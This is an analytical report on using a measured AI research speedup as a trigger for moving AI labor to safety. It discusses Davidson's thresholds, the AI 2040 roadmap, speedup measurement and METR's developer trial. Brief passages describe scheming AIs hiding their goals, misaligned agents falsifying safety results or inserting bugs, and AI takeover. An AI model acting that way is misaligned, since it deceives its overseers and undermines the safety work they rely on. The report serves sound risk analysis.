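# Measured AI research speedup as a trigger for shifting AI labor to safety

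## The proposal: let the speedup decide when labor moves to safety

AI companies now use AI for part of the research that leads to their next systems. The AI research speedup is the factor by which AI makes this research faster. At a speedup of 2x, research goes twice as fast as it would without AI. Several people who study AI safety have proposed that developers measure this speedup and, once it passes a level they set beforehand, move AI labor and computing power from capabilities research, which makes AI systems more capable, to safety research, which makes them safer or better understood.

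Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, gives an idea of how much AI labor could shift to safety. Its *When AI builds itself* says that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code being merged into the company's codebase as of May 2026. In August, about 30,000 AI agents, programs that use a model to carry out multi-step tasks, were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. Anthropic also rates Claude as "leading" 26% of its AI research and development, using a scale from the nonprofit Epoch AI. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that "leading" means the AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic found no area of the work in which Claude operated without human involvement.

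Someone has to decide what those agents work on. A thousand of them could look for cheaper ways to train the next Claude or build tests that catch a model deceiving its overseers, but the same chips can't do both at once. A developer's safety share is the fraction of its research labor, human and AI, that goes to safety. In a sample week in July 2026, Anthropic spent about 6% of its research computing power on safety, and about 12% of the computing power used for research that AI itself carried out. Anthropic calls both figures conservative because it counted work as capabilities work when it helped safety and capabilities equally. The figures measure computing power, so they only approximate the safety share, but they are a reasonable starting point for thinking about how far a shift would have to go.

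A trigger would replace part of that ongoing choice with a rule that the developer sets in advance. The rule has a measurement (how much faster research goes because of AI), a level (3x, say) and an action to take when the measurement reaches that level. Much writing on automated AI research supplies only some of these. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) considers a lab heavily automated when giving up its AI agents would reduce its productivity more than laying off half its engineers and researchers. The paper recommends safeguards that developers should have ready by then. But it calls its thresholds "communication tools, not triggers for action", and nobody is required to act when a lab crosses one.

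The Institute for Progress (IFP), a policy think tank, came closer to a full trigger in August 2026, after more than 1,300 employees of AI companies had asked the US government to help build the means to "pace" automated AI research. It proposed that policymakers identify which automated research activities are likely to pose severe risks, set thresholds for them, and give companies incentives to move chips and talent to other work once they cross one. That work could be safety research, defenses for society at large, or putting existing AI to wider use. IFP argues for concrete thresholds because people who disagree about pacing often disagree about how far automation will go. Someone who expects automation never to reach a threshold gives up little by agreeing to act if it does.

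### Davidson's danger level

Tom Davidson had already given numbers for all three parts in March 2025, in Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress*. He presented it as a rough research note for companies writing responsible scaling policies, which are public commitments about the safeguards they must have in place before developing more capable models.

Davidson measures the pace of software progress, meaning improvement in AI that comes from better algorithms, data and tools rather than more computing power. One way to track it is by how quickly the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability falls. Davidson's danger level is AI that could make software progress 3x faster than it was in 2020–23. Suppose a lab's training requirements used to halve every 12 months. At 3x they would halve every 4 months, or three times a year, so a year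 later the same chips could do training that would have needed 8 times as many. Davidson compares this to going from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 in one year with no additional training compute, except that the starting system would already be extremely capable.

He gives other reasons for picking 3x. A speedup of that size would probably require AI that can automate more than 75% of AI research tasks. Prompting methods, the software around agents, and the cost of running models would also improve 3x faster. Progress might speed up significantly more soon afterwards.

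The number reflects a worry about how software progress affects competition between labs. When progress depends on chips, a lab must wait for the next generation of hardware or for investors' money. Rivals can also roughly observe how many chips a lab has, and so rule out that it is secretly racing ahead. Fast software progress removes both the delay and the reassurance, so labs may feel they must rush. A lab that pulls ahead could gain dangerous capabilities, or a great deal of illegitimate power, before regulators notice.

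Davidson wants labs to be ready for a 3x speedup, so he proposes two warning signs that would appear earlier. The simpler one is that a lab makes three years' worth of software progress, at the 2020–23 pace, in 18 months or less, plausibly because of AI. That is a 2x speedup, and for the lab whose requirements used to halve yearly, it means an eightfold reduction in 18 months. The long window is meant to keep a lucky streak from triggering the warning, and Davidson accepts a shorter one (a year's progress in six months) if AI is very likely the cause. He expects the cause to be fairly obvious to people inside the lab, with randomized trials and staff surveys to settle doubts and show outsiders the basis for the judgment. If the cause is unclear, a lab that makes three years' progress in 18 months should still pause for long enough to find it.

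This sign doesn't help if AI's contribution jumps, because the lab could go from 2x to 3x before anyone had finished measuring. So Davidson adds a test of whether the models can do enough AI research tasks alone that they might soon make 3x possible. The test can be crude, as long as it is very implausible that a model could fail it and still bring about a 3x speedup. For example, a lab might pick ten research tasks and argue that a model that can't do five of them unaided won't speed up progress much. If a model passes but the lab doubts it would speed up research much, Davidson proposes that the lab pause, give a few employees access, and test how much more they get done.

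When either sign appears, the lab pauses development unless it has protections in place. The ones he puts first are:

- information security good enough to stop a state from stealing the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained system, and to hold against the lab's own AIs;
- alignment (getting AI systems to pursue what their developers intend), limits on what the AIs can do, and monitoring, which together must keep a misaligned AI from quietly corrupting the training of its successors;
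- an outside organization that signs off on high-stakes decisions, among them any decision to improve capabilities rapidly.

Davidson lists the shift of labor further down, among measures that he says feel "somewhat lower priority", and omits it from the list in his summary. He suggests something like a commitment to use more than twice as much inference compute for solving alignment as for improving capabilities. Inference compute is the computing power used to run trained models, including AI agents, so it roughly measures AI labor. Davidson excludes training compute and any compute used to serve paying customers. He briefly argues that once AI is this powerful and speeds up software progress this much, its main use should be to solve alignment rather than to push capabilities further.

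A ratio above 2 to 1 means that more than two thirds of this computing power goes to alignment. Anthropic's 12% is not exactly comparable, because it covers a somewhat different quantity and "safety" is a broader category than "alignment". Still, a lab in Anthropic's position would have to increase its share roughly fivefold.

Davidson would let a lab drop the commitment in two cases. The first is if there is consensus that the lab has found an alignment method that keeps working however capable the systems become. The second is if the lab demonstrably risks falling behind a less cautious rival that spends a smaller fraction of its compute on alignment, in which case it can declare that it is in a dire situation. This second exception could excuse most labs in a close race, since most of them believe that someone behind them is less careful. Much depends on the word "demonstrably", because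 a lab can only demonstrate this risk if it knows how its rival divides its compute, and few labs publish that information.

Davidson calls this the protective measure he is "least sure about". He says that the 2x figure and the choice of inference compute as the yardstick are somewhat arbitrary, that it might be better to require a high absolute level of alignment, and that alignment work may be hard to separate cleanly from other work. In the Forethought note, the speedup triggers a pause, and moving labor is one of several conditions for continuing. The proposal that a measured speedup should itself move labor to safety is a stronger reading, which he does not quite commit to.

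### The boundary in the AI 2040 roadmap

The labor itself matters more in the alignment roadmap that Ryan Greenblatt and Thomas Larsen wrote in 2026 as a supplement to AI 2040, a scenario for the future of AI development. *ai 2040 plan a* describes the roadmap as written from a "Plan C perspective", which assumes much less lead time. In Plan C, a responsible company leads its rivals by one to twelve months, and its leaders will accept large sacrifices, such as slowing down for several months, to reduce the risk of AI takeover.

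Greenblatt and Larsen divide what that company should do into phases. In the preparation phase, which has already begun, AIs are too weak to pose major existential risks directly and cannot yet transform safety work. It lasts until AIs either yield more than a 3x labor speedup or can do virtually all of a reasonably senior research engineer's job at the company. Labor speedup is the factor by which all staff would have to work faster, without AI, to match what they achieve with it. The engineer's job is defined as it was done remotely in early 2025, which is sensible because the job changes as AI takes over parts of it.

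At that boundary, AIs become very useful for speeding up safety work, but scheming also becomes a serious concern. An AI might pursue its own goals while hiding them from its developers, and by then it would be capable enough to cause serious trouble if nobody had prepared for it. The company then has to keep possibly untrustworthy AIs in check while getting as much good safety research out of them as it can.

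By default, Greenblatt and Larsen would have the company keep making its AIs more capable until they could, if they were also trustworthy, take over the management of AI development from humans. The company would then pause, use most of its lead for safety, and hand over. The reasoning seems to be that stronger AIs do more safety research in a month of slowdown, so a company that can slow down for only a few months should do it late. Greenblatt and Larsen accept some added risk of losing control by continuing. They would slow down earlier if the company had a large lead, or if its methods for keeping AIs in check stopped working sooner. Davidson, by contrast, wants a pause at 2x unless the protections are already in place. The disagreement is largely over whether a company can safely use AIs between those two points, and how much lead it has.

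The roadmap describes itself as a "very rough draft", closer to internal research notes than to a finished product. It says a takeover by misaligned AI is arguably the most likely outcome of Plan C, because the plan leaves so little time and effort for safety, and it predicts that companies will in practice do something much less reasonable.

Davidson's 3x threshold refers to how fast software improves, while Greenblatt and Larsen's refers to how much faster staff effectively work. Progress also depends on computing power for experiments, so it speeds up by less than staff do. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt guesses that making overall AI progress 2x faster takes about a 5x labor speedup. A lab would therefore probably reach the roadmap's 3x some way before Davidson's.

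### Two premises

Any version of the trigger assumes that the speedup marks both the point at which progress may become too fast to manage and the point at which AI labor becomes worth redirecting to safety. The following sections test both assumptions.

The danger premise rests on a fairly concrete mechanism that Clymer and colleagues call adaptation lag. Developers need time to test new safety protocols, and governments need time to respond to new capabilities, so both fall further behind when capabilities arrive faster. When Clymer and colleagues wrote, in 2025, the American and British AI institutes assessed models only before external release and had no way to track models that companies used internally.

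Whether automation will shorten it is disputed. *When AI Builds AI*, a workshop report by Toner, Beers and colleagues, describes a split between observers who see today's use of AI in research as a step toward full automation and perhaps rapid acceleration, and others who see it as a mundane extension of existing software tools. IFP says that even full automation might only sustain the current trend, and noted in August 2026 that Epoch AI's benchmarking showed no recent speedup.

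More recent evidence from inside a lab points the other way. METR, an organization that measures what AI systems can do, investigated Anthropic with deep access to the company. According to thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR found that capabilities there were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3x to 3x, and that AI probably accounted for most of the acceleration. Davidson's first warning sign is also a doubling, but it is measured against 2020–23 and covers only software progress, while METR looked at capabilities as a whole. If AI was already helping by 2024, the speedup over 2020–23 would be larger than METR's number. METR's finding therefore doesn't settle whether the warning sign has been reached, though it leans toward yes.

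The premise about labor is that if AIs make research much faster, some of that help should be available for safety. But the speedup a company measures will mostly come from capabilities work, which makes up most of what it does. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath et al., 2026) lists whether automation accelerates capabilities more than safety among the questions that existing data may not answer. Greenblatt and Larsen themselves expect the labor multiplier for safety to be smaller, because safety research is more confused and its results are harder to check. If the gap is wide, a company could reach the dangerous level of speedup while its AIs were still mediocre at the safety work it wanted to move them to.

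The other difficulty is trusting the AIs' work. Clymer and colleagues warn that misaligned agents could falsify the results of critical safety experiments, or slip bugs into code to delay progress. The capabilities that make AIs worth reassigning at the roadmap's boundary also make them able to do this. A company that moved thousands of agents to safety on the day its speedup passed 3x would still need a way to tell whether their work was any good.

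## Which speedup: faster tasks, faster staff or faster progress

A lab that reports a 3x productivity gain could mean several different things, and a trigger set at 3x would go off much earlier under some of them than under others. In the Redwood Research post on Mythos Preview, a Claude model from April 2026, Greenblatt separates four questions that people tend to answer with the same word:

- How much longer would last week's work have taken without AI? This is the speedup on current tasks.
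- How many times faster would staff have to be, in meetings as well as in code, to make up for losing AI? This is the labor speedup, as in the AI 2040 roadmap.
- How many times larger would the company have to be, if the new people were as skilled and well informed as the current ones but nobody had AI? This is the extra staff that AI is worth.
- What fraction of the work does AI do? The share of code that AI writes is the usual version.

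None of these is the progress speedup, the factor by which AI itself improves faster.

### One researcher's figures

Suppose a researcher, Ana, works eight hours a day and writes only memos (experiment plans and notes on results) and code. A memo takes an hour with or without AI. A piece of code takes five hours by hand and one hour with an agent. Her lab needs both, so let the value of her day be the square root of the product of the number of memos and the number of pieces of code she writes. METR (2026) uses the same numbers for an imaginary software engineer, in a note on how people switch tasks when AI makes some of them faster.

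Under that formula Ana does best if she spends four hours on each kind of work, with or without the agent. Without it she finishes four memos and four-fifths of a piece of code a day. With it she finishes four memos and four pieces of code. That single change produces all of these figures:

| Measure | How it comes out | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Speedup on her old tasks | 8 hours by hand, 4.8 with AI | 1.67x |
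| Labor speedup (here the same as her value gain) | value of her day rises from 1.79 to 4 | 2.24x |
| Speedup on her current tasks (speed gain) | 24 hours by hand, 8 with AI | 3x |
| Extra staff, if doubling a team adds 60% to its output | enough Anas without AI to reach a value of 4 | about 3.3 |
| Share of her code that AI writes | all of it | 100% |

The 3x correctly answers Greenblatt's first question, but it overstates how much the agent helped Ana. She would never have written that much code by hand, because most of it wasn't worth five hours. The 1.67x understates the help, because it counts only the hours she would save on her old mix of work and leaves out what she gains by writing more code. Her labor speedup is in between, at 2.24x. If she worked that much faster at everything without AI, she would finish about 8.9 memos and 1.8 pieces of code, which the formula values the same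 as the four of each she finishes with the agent.

METR argues that the three measures generally fall in this order, provided people divide their time to get the most value and judge correctly how much AI helps with each task. Cunningham and Whitfill (2026) prove this in *Formal Uplift*, using the economics of price indices. The change in the price of last year's shopping basket and the change in the price of this year's give two estimates of how much the cost of living has changed, and the true change lies between them. METR warns that the order could reverse if researchers don't meet the conditions, for example because they use AI on a task to learn the tool or misjudge the time it saves.

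The gap between the measures also grows as AI improves. In one METR example, a document and a piece of code each take an hour by hand, and AI only halves the time for code. The old-task figure is then 1.33x and the new-task figure is 1.5x. A lab could report either figure with little consequence, but the choice of measure matters a lot at the 2x or 3x where people have proposed to put triggers.

The extra-staff figure is usually the hardest to interpret. People who work in parallel have to coordinate and sometimes duplicate each other's work, so growing a company by some factor helps much less than speeding everyone up by that factor. The 60% in the table is only an assumption. When METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, it expected larger answers to the question of how many AI-less copies of themselves would replace them than to the question of how long the same value would have taken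 them alone. The answers didn't clearly show that, perhaps because few people think about coordination costs while filling in a survey.

Inferring a speedup from the share of work done by AI requires many extra assumptions. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, models research as a large set of tasks, of which AI can do some fraction while people concentrate on the rest. Suppose AI can do unlimited amounts of half the tasks. If extra output on one task can't make up for any shortage on another, research output at most doubles. At the degree of substitution that Tadepalli considers most likely, the limit is about 5.9x. In either case, a lab could truthfully report that AI does half the tasks.

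### Cheap tasks of little worth

Ana's extra code was useful, but AI can also speed up work that has little value. Cunningham, an economist at METR, uses "Cadillac tasks" for work that people take on only because AI has made it quick. Cunningham and Whitfill give the example of one of them, who began building personal apps with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, once the Opus 4.5 model could produce a working app at the first attempt. An app that would have taken him months now took minutes. But he had built almost no apps before, which they take as evidence that the apps weren't worth much to him. The speedup on such tasks can be any number of times larger than the gain in value.

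A few Cadillac tasks can distort the speedup figure for someone's whole week. METR's survey report describes a researcher who spends four hours of the working week on a small website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. If AI did nothing for the other nine-tenths of the week, the speed gain would be 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 30, or 3.9x. In the survey, the median speed gain was 3x, and the median value gain was between 1.4x and 2x depending on the wording of the question. METR had expected a larger gap between the two.

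Time savings estimated from records of AI use have the same problem. METR (2026) used the January 2026 coding-agent transcripts of seven of its technical staff to estimate time savings of about 1.5x to 13x on the tasks they did with the agent. It called this a soft upper bound and thought the true productivity multiplier was substantially lower.

The distortion can affect estimates that start from a list of tasks people did before AI. Tamkin and McCrory estimated in 2025 that Anthropic's Claude chatbot raises productivity across the economy by about 17%. They found that people regularly used it for about 11% of the tasks in O*NET, the American database of occupations, weighted by wages, and that it cut the time per task by 80%. An estimate based on old tasks should be too low, but METR suspects in its note that this one is too high, because each O*NET task covers many smaller jobs. A translator,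 for example, will give the chatbot the paragraphs it translates well, and a 5x speedup on those paragraphs is weak evidence about the rest of the translator's day.

The labor speedup is therefore the better quantity for a trigger, and a lab that surveys its staff to estimate it should ask about value gains rather than speed gains. Speed gains would include dashboards and toy apps, so they could reach 3x with little change in the lab's research. Even a perfect measure of every employee's value gain would be incomplete because, as METR points out, it leaves out changes in how a company organizes itself and any research that AIs do on their own.

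### From labor speedup to progress speedup

Ana's extra experiments have to run somewhere, and the lab's cluster of chips is no larger than it was before she got the agent. A production function is the economist's formula for how much output a given mix of inputs yields. The simplest common one, Cobb-Douglas, raises each input to a power and multiplies the results. Greenblatt's guess for AI research has that form:

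research progress = labor^0.55 × compute^0.45

Labor is the labor speedup and compute is the computing power available for experiments, both measured as multiples of their starting values. The exponents add up to 1, so doubling both inputs doubles the rate of progress. Doubling labor alone multiplies the rate by only 2^0.55, or about 1.46.

Greenblatt applies this to a 4x labor speedup, the figure Anthropic reported from a staff poll on Mythos Preview. With compute unchanged, research goes about 2.15x (4^0.55) as fast. But this research only improves algorithms, and some AI progress comes from training with more compute, which faster staff can't supply. Greenblatt attributes about two-thirds of progress to algorithms and one-third to training compute. Only the algorithmic part goes 2.15x as fast, so overall progress goes about 1.75x as fast.

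Working backwards through the same steps gives the labor speedup that would double overall progress. Research progress makes up two-thirds of overall progress and the other third doesn't speed up, so research progress has to be 2.5x as fast. That takes a labor speedup of 2.5^(1/0.55), or about 5.3x.

If everyone at Ana's lab were like Ana, a 2.24x labor speedup would mean about 1.56x research progress and 1.37x overall AI progress. A report could therefore correctly describe the same change as a 3x or a 1.37x speedup. Greenblatt's low-confidence guess for the labor speedup at Anthropic in April 2026 was about 1.55x, which by this formula would make AI progress only about 1.2x as fast.

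The exponent is also a guess. Greenblatt calls 0.7 and 0.3 "somewhat plausible" and says they make a big difference. The table shows the size of that difference. Its last column gives the labor speedup needed, with compute unchanged, for 3x research progress, which is roughly what Davidson's danger level requires.

| Exponent on labor | Overall progress at 4x labor speedup | Labor speedup for 2x overall progress | Labor speedup for 3x research progress |
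|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 2.1x | 3.7x | 4.8x |
| 0.55 | 1.75x | 5.3x | 7.4x |
| 0.3 | 1.3x | 21x | 39x |

Suppose a developer promises to act when AI doubles overall progress, and estimates that progress from its staff's labor speedup. It would act at a labor speedup of 3.7x with the first exponent and 21x with the last, and nobody has measured which exponent is right. Greenblatt thinks a formula of this kind holds for increases below about 30x, so he would probably not trust the 39x figure.

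The uncertainty is much smaller when converting a labor speedup into a speedup in overall progress. If a developer sets its trigger at a 4x labor speedup, overall progress at that point is between 1.3x and 2.1x. This is some reason to define the trigger in terms of labor, which the developer can at least try to measure. But because the exponent is uncertain, the developer would still be unsure how dangerous the chosen level is.

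A lab's accounts might narrow the range. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) use a standard result that if a company spends its research budget efficiently, each input's share of the spending equals its exponent. They cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. An exponent of one-third would put the labor speedup needed for 2x overall progress at nearly 16x, close to the end of the table that is pessimistic about speedups. But the estimate is for the cost of training models, and the result requires shares of all research spending. Cunningham and colleagues found no data on what labs spend on running AI for research, though labs have these numbers and could publish them.

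The result also depends on Greenblatt's other constant, the two-thirds share of progress attributed to algorithms. Tadepalli uses an estimate that algorithms account for 46% of the growth in time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in skilled-human time, that it completes at a stated success rate. With 46% in place of two-thirds and the exponent still at 0.55, doubling overall progress takes about an 8x labor speedup. The two shares aren't strictly comparable, since time horizons are only one measure of progress, but switching from one to the other changes the result as much as many disagreements about the exponent would.

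### Does doubling progress take 5x, 8x or 40x?

In the system card for Mythos Preview, a document on the model's abilities and risks, Anthropic estimated that doubling overall progress through staff productivity would take an uplift "roughly an order of magnitude larger than what we observe". That would be about 40x if the observed uplift was the 4x from the staff poll.

Greenblatt is very skeptical that it could take a 40x labor speedup to double the pace of overall progress. By his formula, a 40x labor speedup would make progress 5.4x as fast. For it to make progress only 2x as fast, the exponent on labor would have to be about 0.25, lower than the lowest value he finds plausible. He understands the model of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, to imply that doubling the pace takes a labor speedup of about 8x. His own calculation is a simplified version of that model with somewhat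 different constants.

Part of this disagreement may not be real. Greenblatt allows that poll respondents may have reported a general impression rather than a defined kind of uplift, in which case Anthropic might only mean that it expects progress to double by the time the same poll returns 40x. If so, the poll's numbers can't go into his formula, and outsiders can't work out from the system card what labor speedup Anthropic would consider alarming. Greenblatt asked Anthropic to publish its modeling or have a third party review it. The answer matters for a trigger because the gap between 5x and 40x probably covers several generations of models.

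Cunningham and colleagues examined whether each gain in AI speeds up research enough to make the next gain come faster without more staff or chips. By their rough calibration, this requires each extra point on Epoch's index of AI capabilities to raise research effort by at least 15%. They spread the 4x figure, which they think is very likely too high, over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. That gives about 9% a point, short of the requirement. The 9% also treats a gain in staff productivity as an equal gain in research output, and applying Greenblatt's formula to the 4x first lowers it to about 5%. Cunningham and colleagues expect the return per point to be rising, so the shortfall may not hold for the next few models.

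### If labor and compute substitute poorly

Cobb-Douglas rests on the optimistic assumption that each doubling of staff speed raises research progress by the same percentage, however fast staff already are and even if compute never grows. Someone who thinks that ideas eventually have to be tested in large, expensive experiments will doubt this. Ana can plan her experiments more carefully and run small ones first, but at some point she may have to wait for chips.

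A more general formula covers both views. The constant elasticity of substitution function, or CES, adds a number for how easily one input can replace the other, called the elasticity of substitution and usually written σ:

progress = [0.55 × labor^ρ + 0.45 × compute^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, illustrates the extremes with shoes and spreads. Left and right shoes are complements, with σ = 0, because extra left shoes don't help anyone who is short of right ones. Butter and margarine are substitutes, with σ well above 1. At σ = 1 the formula becomes Cobb-Douglas. Below 1, fixed compute limits output no matter how much labor is added.

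With Greenblatt's weights and σ at 0.5, infinitely fast staff would bring research progress to 2.2x and overall progress to 1.8x. A trigger set at 2x overall progress would then never go off unless compute grew, however good the agents became. At σ = 0.61, doubling overall progress takes a labor speedup of about 13x. A σ a little above 0.5 raises that to 40x, so Anthropic's estimate makes sense if labor and compute substitute poorly. It's unclear from the system card whether Anthropic holds that view.

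The 0.61 is Tadepalli's baseline, taken from GATE, Epoch AI's model of how automation affects the economy. Tadepalli lets it range from 0 to 0.83. It describes how well research tasks replace one another and how well AI labor replaces human labor. Tadepalli's model deliberately leaves out experiment compute, so it is a stretch to use the figure for the trade-off between labor and experiments. The figures economists usually choose for models like these, between 0.5 and 0.67, also draw on economy-wide estimates for capital and labor, which are weak evidence about Ana's trade-off between compute and research labor.

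*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) appears to contain the only direct estimate of σ for AI labs, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. In that period, computing got much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If labs responded by buying far more compute per researcher, that suggests the two are substitutes, and on this reading the data gave σ = 2.58.

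They then re-estimated the model assuming that labor combines with the number of near-frontier experiments a lab can run, rather than with its raw computing power. The reason for this change is that an experiment of comparable size needs more computing power as the leading models get larger. This version gave σ = −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from 0, where neither input can substitute for the other.

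So the same 27 observations (one per lab per year) support both sides, depending on what counts as the second input. Whitfill and Wu don't say which version is right. The first rests on better data, but if it were correct, accounting for the size of training runs shouldn't have changed its estimate, and it did. They had no figures for research compute, so they assumed that every lab in every year used a third as much for research as for training, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute that year went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs. A ratio that is wrong by the same factor throughout wouldn't bias the results, but Whitfill and Wu warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong if the true ratio changed over the decade. They also assume that AI did none of the research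 labor before 2025, which is reasonable for those years but means the estimates provide little evidence about a lab whose labor has become 10x faster.

Cunningham and colleagues call the evidence inconclusive and list ways to improve it. A lab could give teams randomly chosen numbers of researchers and amounts of experiment compute and compare their progress, though this would be expensive. It could also run the experiment with AI agents in place of some researchers. A survey would be cheaper than either. The lab could ask its research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. If doubling either one alone adds little and doubling both adds a lot, the inputs are complements. The survey would have the usual problems of surveys, but each side of the argument now relies mostly on intuition about what slows research, and the managers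 would at least be judging their own teams.

### What growth in compute adds

Every conversion so far has held compute fixed, but compute at AI labs is growing very fast. In a July 2026 note, with which some colleagues at METR disagree, Kwa argues that the compute a lab buys speeds up its research but doesn't count toward a threshold like Anthropic's 2x, which includes only the speedup caused by AI.

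Kwa uses Greenblatt's formula for research progress alone, without the step for training compute. Doubling research progress with compute fixed takes a labor speedup of about 3.52x. If reaching that speedup takes two years and compute grows 8x in the meantime (slightly conservative, since compute is tripling every year), the extra compute multiplies research progress by 8^0.45, or about 2.55x, on top of the 2x from labor. Research would then be going 5.1x as fast as at the start of the two years by the time the lab reached its threshold.

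Outsiders watching models improve might see far less than a fivefold change from Kwa's 5.1x speedup, because much of it would go into keeping the old pace. Greenblatt's formula gives progress at an instant and does not account for research getting harder as labs use up the easier ideas. Cunningham and colleagues assume in their calibration that research effort and the efficiency of algorithms have both been tripling every year. If so, labs have had to triple their effort annually just to keep algorithms improving at a steady rate, which is a 9x increase over two years. Kwa's 5.1x leaves out growth in the number of researchers, which would close some or all of the gap between 5.1x and 9x.

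Kwa's objection to the threshold still stands. Adaptation lag grows with the total pace of progress, whether that comes from agents or from a new data center, so a rule meant to limit the lag would need to be based on total pace. A rule meant to identify when AI labor is worth moving to safety would need to be based on the labor speedup, for which data centers are irrelevant. A single figure for AI-attributable progress suits neither rule very well, and it is also the figure that depends most on the unmeasured exponent.

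Rising difficulty can also hide AI's speedup from a lab. If AI doubled the lab's research effort while new ideas became twice as hard to find, the lab would progress at the same rate as it did before it had any agents.

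## Randomized trials of developers with and without AI

To measure its labor speedup, a lab has to know how long its staff's work would have taken without AI, which nobody observes. When Epoch AI estimated this for AI-assisted code, it had to use AI models as judges, and it called their estimates noisy. A randomized trial avoids this guesswork by randomly assigning people's tasks to be done with or without AI. Any difference in how long the two groups of tasks take then comes from AI or chance, and chance matters less as the number of tasks grows.

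METR ran its first trial of this kind from February to June 2025, and Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. Each developer listed real tasks, such as bug reports and feature requests, from a software project they already worked on, and split up larger ones so that none would take more than about two hours. They forecast how long each task would take with and without AI, and then a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on it. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool or none, and otherwise they had to avoid generative AI entirely. They usually recorded their screens, sent the finished code through the project's normal review, and reported how long the task had taken, including fixes after review.

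In METR's trial, developers defined each task before random assignment, so the main thing AI could change was how long the task took. Many studies instead count lines of code or finished tasks. AI can raise both without anyone getting more done, because it writes longer code or because people split their work into smaller tasks.

The forecasts deal with another problem. Some tasks take minutes and others take hours, so the coin could easily give one group the harder tasks. Becker and colleagues therefore fitted this equation:

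log(time) = α + β × AI + δ × log(forecast time without AI) + error

AI is 1 if the developer could use it and 0 otherwise. The forecast is a proxy for task difficulty, and β is the effect of AI after adjusting for difficulty. In a simple comparison of averages, tasks with AI took 34% longer, but those tasks were also slightly harder according to the developers' forecasts. Adjusting for difficulty reduced the figure to 19%.

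A trial measures the speedup on a list of tasks, so the result depends on which tasks are on the list. Ana, from the worked example above, would get 1.67x if she entered her old mix of tasks and 3x if she entered her current one. Many of the tasks in METR's trial existed before the study began, so its result is probably closer to the kind of speedup Ana would get from her old mix.

### Slower with AI, and sure of the opposite

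Sixteen developers completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. On average they had worked on their project for five years, and the projects had more than a million lines of code. METR paid them $150 an hour. When AI was allowed, they mostly used Cursor Pro, a code editor with built-in AI, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. Before starting, the developers had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after the study they still believed it had cut their time by 20%. METR also asked economists and machine learning experts, who expected cuts of 39% and 38%, respectively.

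Speedup is the old time divided by the new time, so tasks that take 1.19 times as long with AI have a speedup of 0.84x. The developers believed it was 1.25x, so a lab that had relied on their opinion would have overstated the speedup by about half. Their forecasts of task times were otherwise fairly good, correlating at about 0.6 with the actual times. They could tell long tasks from short ones but were wrong about whether AI would help.

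Since the developers could always ignore the AI, one might expect it to make no difference at worst. A slowdown means that they kept using it on tasks where it cost them time. Becker and colleagues went through 21 possible explanations and found evidence for five:

- The developers were too optimistic about AI, and so overused it.
- They knew their projects very well, which left AI less to add. AI slowed them more on tasks of a kind they had often done before.
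- The projects were large and complicated, and developers reported that AI did worse in them.
- The AI was unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions, and more than half said they often had to make major changes to its code.
- Much of what a developer needs to know about an old project isn't written down anywhere, so the AI didn't have it.

Becker and colleagues labeled 143 hours of screen recordings in steps of about ten seconds. With AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share prompting, waiting for the AI, reviewing its output, and doing nothing visible on screen. Reviewing and cleaning up AI output took about 9% of their time and waiting took about 4%. Together, these add up to a little less than the extra time AI added, even before counting any time saved on writing code, so no single activity seems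 to explain the slowdown.

Becker and colleagues warn against relying on any one of these explanations, because the trial was too small to split into subgroups. One explanation is that the developers hadn't learned to use the tools, since only 44% had used Cursor before. The slowdown did not shrink over their first 50 hours or so of use, but the one developer with more than 50 hours appeared to be about 25% faster with AI. After publication, a second developer reported that he had misstated his experience and had more than 100 hours. AI had slowed him down, and including his tasks brings the estimate for developers with more than 50 hours, now based on two people, to roughly zero.

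The main result held up better. Timing tasks from the recordings instead of the developers' reports gave nearly the same slowdown. Developers left seven tasks unfinished without AI and six with it, and the slowdown among those who finished everything was 21%. Developers who thought AI had led them to do more than the task required were slowed less than the others. One would expect the opposite if the extra time had gone into extra work.

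Becker and colleagues don't claim that AI slows down most developers or that it fails to help people in other fields. They also don't rule out that better prompting, more computing power per request or much more practice would have produced a speedup even in their setting. Developers finished most of the tasks in February and March 2025, so the result applies to models that are now far out of date. The study is still very useful evidence about developers' opinions of the speedup, because researchers rarely both ask for estimates and measure the actual effect.

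### Earlier trials found large gains on easier ground

Most earlier trials had found large benefits from AI. In the best known, by Peng and colleagues (2023), 95 freelance programmers wrote a small web server in JavaScript. A randomly chosen group used GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests code as the programmer types, and finished in 55.8% less time, a 2.26x speedup. According to *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026), the confidence interval ran from 21% to 89%, or from 1.27x to 9.1x. *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026) misreports the result as a "55.8% productivity increase", which would be a speedup of only 1.56x.

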